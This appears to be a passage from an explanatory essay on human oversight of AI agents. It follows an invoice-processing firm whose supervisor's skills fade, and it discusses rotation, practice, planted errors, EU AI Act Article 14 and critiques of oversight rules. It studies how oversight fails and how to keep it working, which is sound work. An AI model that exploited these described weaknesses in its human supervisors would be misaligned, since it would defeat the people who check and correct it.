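The supervisor matters most in steps 3 to 5, where she needs contacts, a clear request and the authority to refuse. If a request only asks her to approve a payment, she might block half of the unauthorized payments that reach her. If there are ten a year and each costs 3,000 euros, the firm loses 15,000 euros. If showing her the limit and the combined total helps her block 80%, the loss falls to 6,000 euros. Asking colleagues about large or unusual bills might similarly raise the share of undocumented disputes she catches from 30% to 70%.

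The table shows how the assignment changes if her correctness checks weaken over three years.

| Judgment | Faults a year, and loss from each (invented) | Her hit rate at first, then after three years (invented) | Assignment at first | Assignment after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness check (tax category) | 20, at 1,500 euros | 90%, then 60% | Supervisor, with the accountant settling the bills she questions | Accountant checks all 200 bills |
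| Compliance check (second quote) | 40, at 300 euros | 90%, then 90% | Program, before the firm orders the work | Program |
| Authorization (payments without a matching order) | 10, at 3,000 euros | 80%, then 80% | Supervisor, with a full request; payment system blocks unverified accounts | No change |
| Missing-context check (undocumented disputes) | 10, at 2,000 euros | 70%, then 60% | Supervisor, after asking staff | Supervisor, who also forwards every reply to the accountant |

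The firm leaves the missing-context check with the supervisor, even though she has become worse at it and her hit rate is now 60%, because the accountant doesn't know the site manager and the program can't phone him. Her hit rate on the tax check is also 60%, but the firm takes that check away from her because it has a better option.

### Keeping the skill alive

The firm could instead try to keep her good at tax categories. With a hit rate of 90%, she saves it 4,840 euros a year compared with sending every bill to the accountant. Her time costs 40 euros an hour, so practice that keeps her at that level is worth up to about 120 hours a year.

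It may be worth more than that as insurance. If the agent breaks down in the week the tax return is due, someone has to prepare the entries. Gaube and colleagues treat such a handover as the least demanding form of effective oversight, but for a deskilled supervisor it may be the hardest, because she has to do the work herself. Outside accountants can't always take over. If they also start supervising agents instead of preparing entries, they may lose the skill the firm is paying for.

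Mitchell and colleagues propose that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that organisations should require such practice, just as pilots have to practise flying without the autopilot. Neither reports a trial. The studies of pilots, doctors and puzzle solvers give some hints, though they weren't designed to test a practice programme.

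Regular unaided work probably helps most when the person struggles with the hard part before getting help, as the puzzle experiment suggested. But doing some work unaided doesn't guarantee that a person will keep the skill. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they still worked without AI on some days, while the rate at the Japanese centre held steady. The Polish decline may have had causes other than lost skill. The supervisor could prepare every tenth building bill from scratch, including the tax category, then compare her entry with the accountant's.

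People can rehearse rare faults in a simulator, but they may learn only the faults it includes. That may be why refresher training didn't help the 747 pilots with puzzling instrument readings. An accounting simulator can be a folder of old bills with known answers. The firm should keep adding new kinds of bills, especially after a change in the law, and tell her the answers the same day, since she gets so little feedback from her ordinary queue.

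Rotation can mean moving people between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, to prevent fatigue and dependence on the AI. Only the second gives the supervisor practice in the skill she is losing. A month in purchasing might refresh her attention and introduce her to people who know about disputes, but it wouldn't teach her the current tax rules. The Polish doctors' schedule resembled the second kind, so their results are a reason for caution here too.

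The supervisor can also form a view before she sees the agent's. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record for later review. But people may still give up a correct view, as the 46 physicians who answered medical questions before seeing a model's advice often did when the model was wrong. They might have done even worse if they had seen the advice first, but the experiment didn't test this. Even if the supervisor gives way too easily, she has practised choosing a category, and the firm can see from her first answers whether she still has the skill. It could also send the accountant every bill where her first answer differed from the agent's, whether or not she later changed her mind.

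Mitchell and colleagues propose many other changes, including enforced breaks, shared shifts and an end to productivity targets that reward quick approval. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test the proposals. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that curb overreliance, and that metrics for good supervision are subject to Goodhart's law: a metric becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve their score. For example, if the firm rewards long review times, a supervisor can leave an invoice open without reading it.

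Some of the measures that Mitchell and colleagues suggest also depend on knowledge that a deskilled supervisor lacks. One is to interrupt important decisions with questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" This could help an accountant who knows which facts separate a repair from an improvement, but one who has forgotten them may have no answer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and audits can still work as a supervisor's judgment declines, because they don't depend on her judgment at that moment. They also propose that nobody who benefits from an agent's output being approved should oversee that agent. This is feasible in an accounts department, but hard to reconcile with their observation that the users of most agents also oversee them.

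### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers have to supply these systems in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
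- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 does not require overseers to be able to do the work without the system. The nearest requirement, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It sets no test of competence, and someone competent when appointed may not be three years later. The World Economic Forum article proposes that rules should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system. Planting errors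 would be one way to test this.

Requiring awareness of automation bias may not achieve much either. Faulty advice still lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, despite their training.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The consolidated text marks no changes to Article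 14.

An agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, since Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The invoice firm can still use Article 14 as a checklist, but even if it gives its supervisor everything on the list, she might not recognize an improvement when she reads about one.

### Oversight that nobody can perform

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He wrote that people generally can't do what these rules expect, such as spotting and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, and that the rules then legitimize flawed systems because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which should have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that the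 planned oversight works before adopting one. The public should be able to review both the justification and the evidence.

Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern. They cite Green's point that human oversight may sometimes be impossible, and warn that poor designs can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

The field studies support Green's first step only in part. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they could overrule, but the child welfare screeners, who had heard the calls themselves, made up for many faulty risk scores. People can sometimes provide the oversight that the rules call for if they have information the system lacks. Green's demand for evidence in advance is reasonable because an agency can't tell whether its overseers can correct the system's errors until it tests them.

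There is still a case for keeping a person responsible even when she can't catch most errors, such as wrong tax categories, herself. The roofer needs somebody to call when his payment doesn't arrive, and somebody has to be able to switch the agent off, correct its mistakes and explain them to the tax authority. A person who has to answer for the results also has a reason to pay for good checks.

When something goes wrong, the firm may blame whoever is nearest. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for failures that others helped cause, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. They recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or require it to redo the work, and give those people time to do so.

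*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the oversight a company is capable of from the oversight it carries out, since a company that automates AI research may skip checks to save time or money. In the invoice firm, the finance manager decides whether to pay the accountant 12,000 euros a year, so he should answer for the arrangement as a whole. The supervisor should answer for the payments she approves and for asking the site manager about unusual bills. If a tax audit finds that the roof was in the wrong category, the accountant should explain the decision if he made it. But if the finance manager had cancelled the accountant's checks to save money, knowing that the supervisor caught only 60% of such errors, he should explain it, even if the supervisor's name is on the approval.
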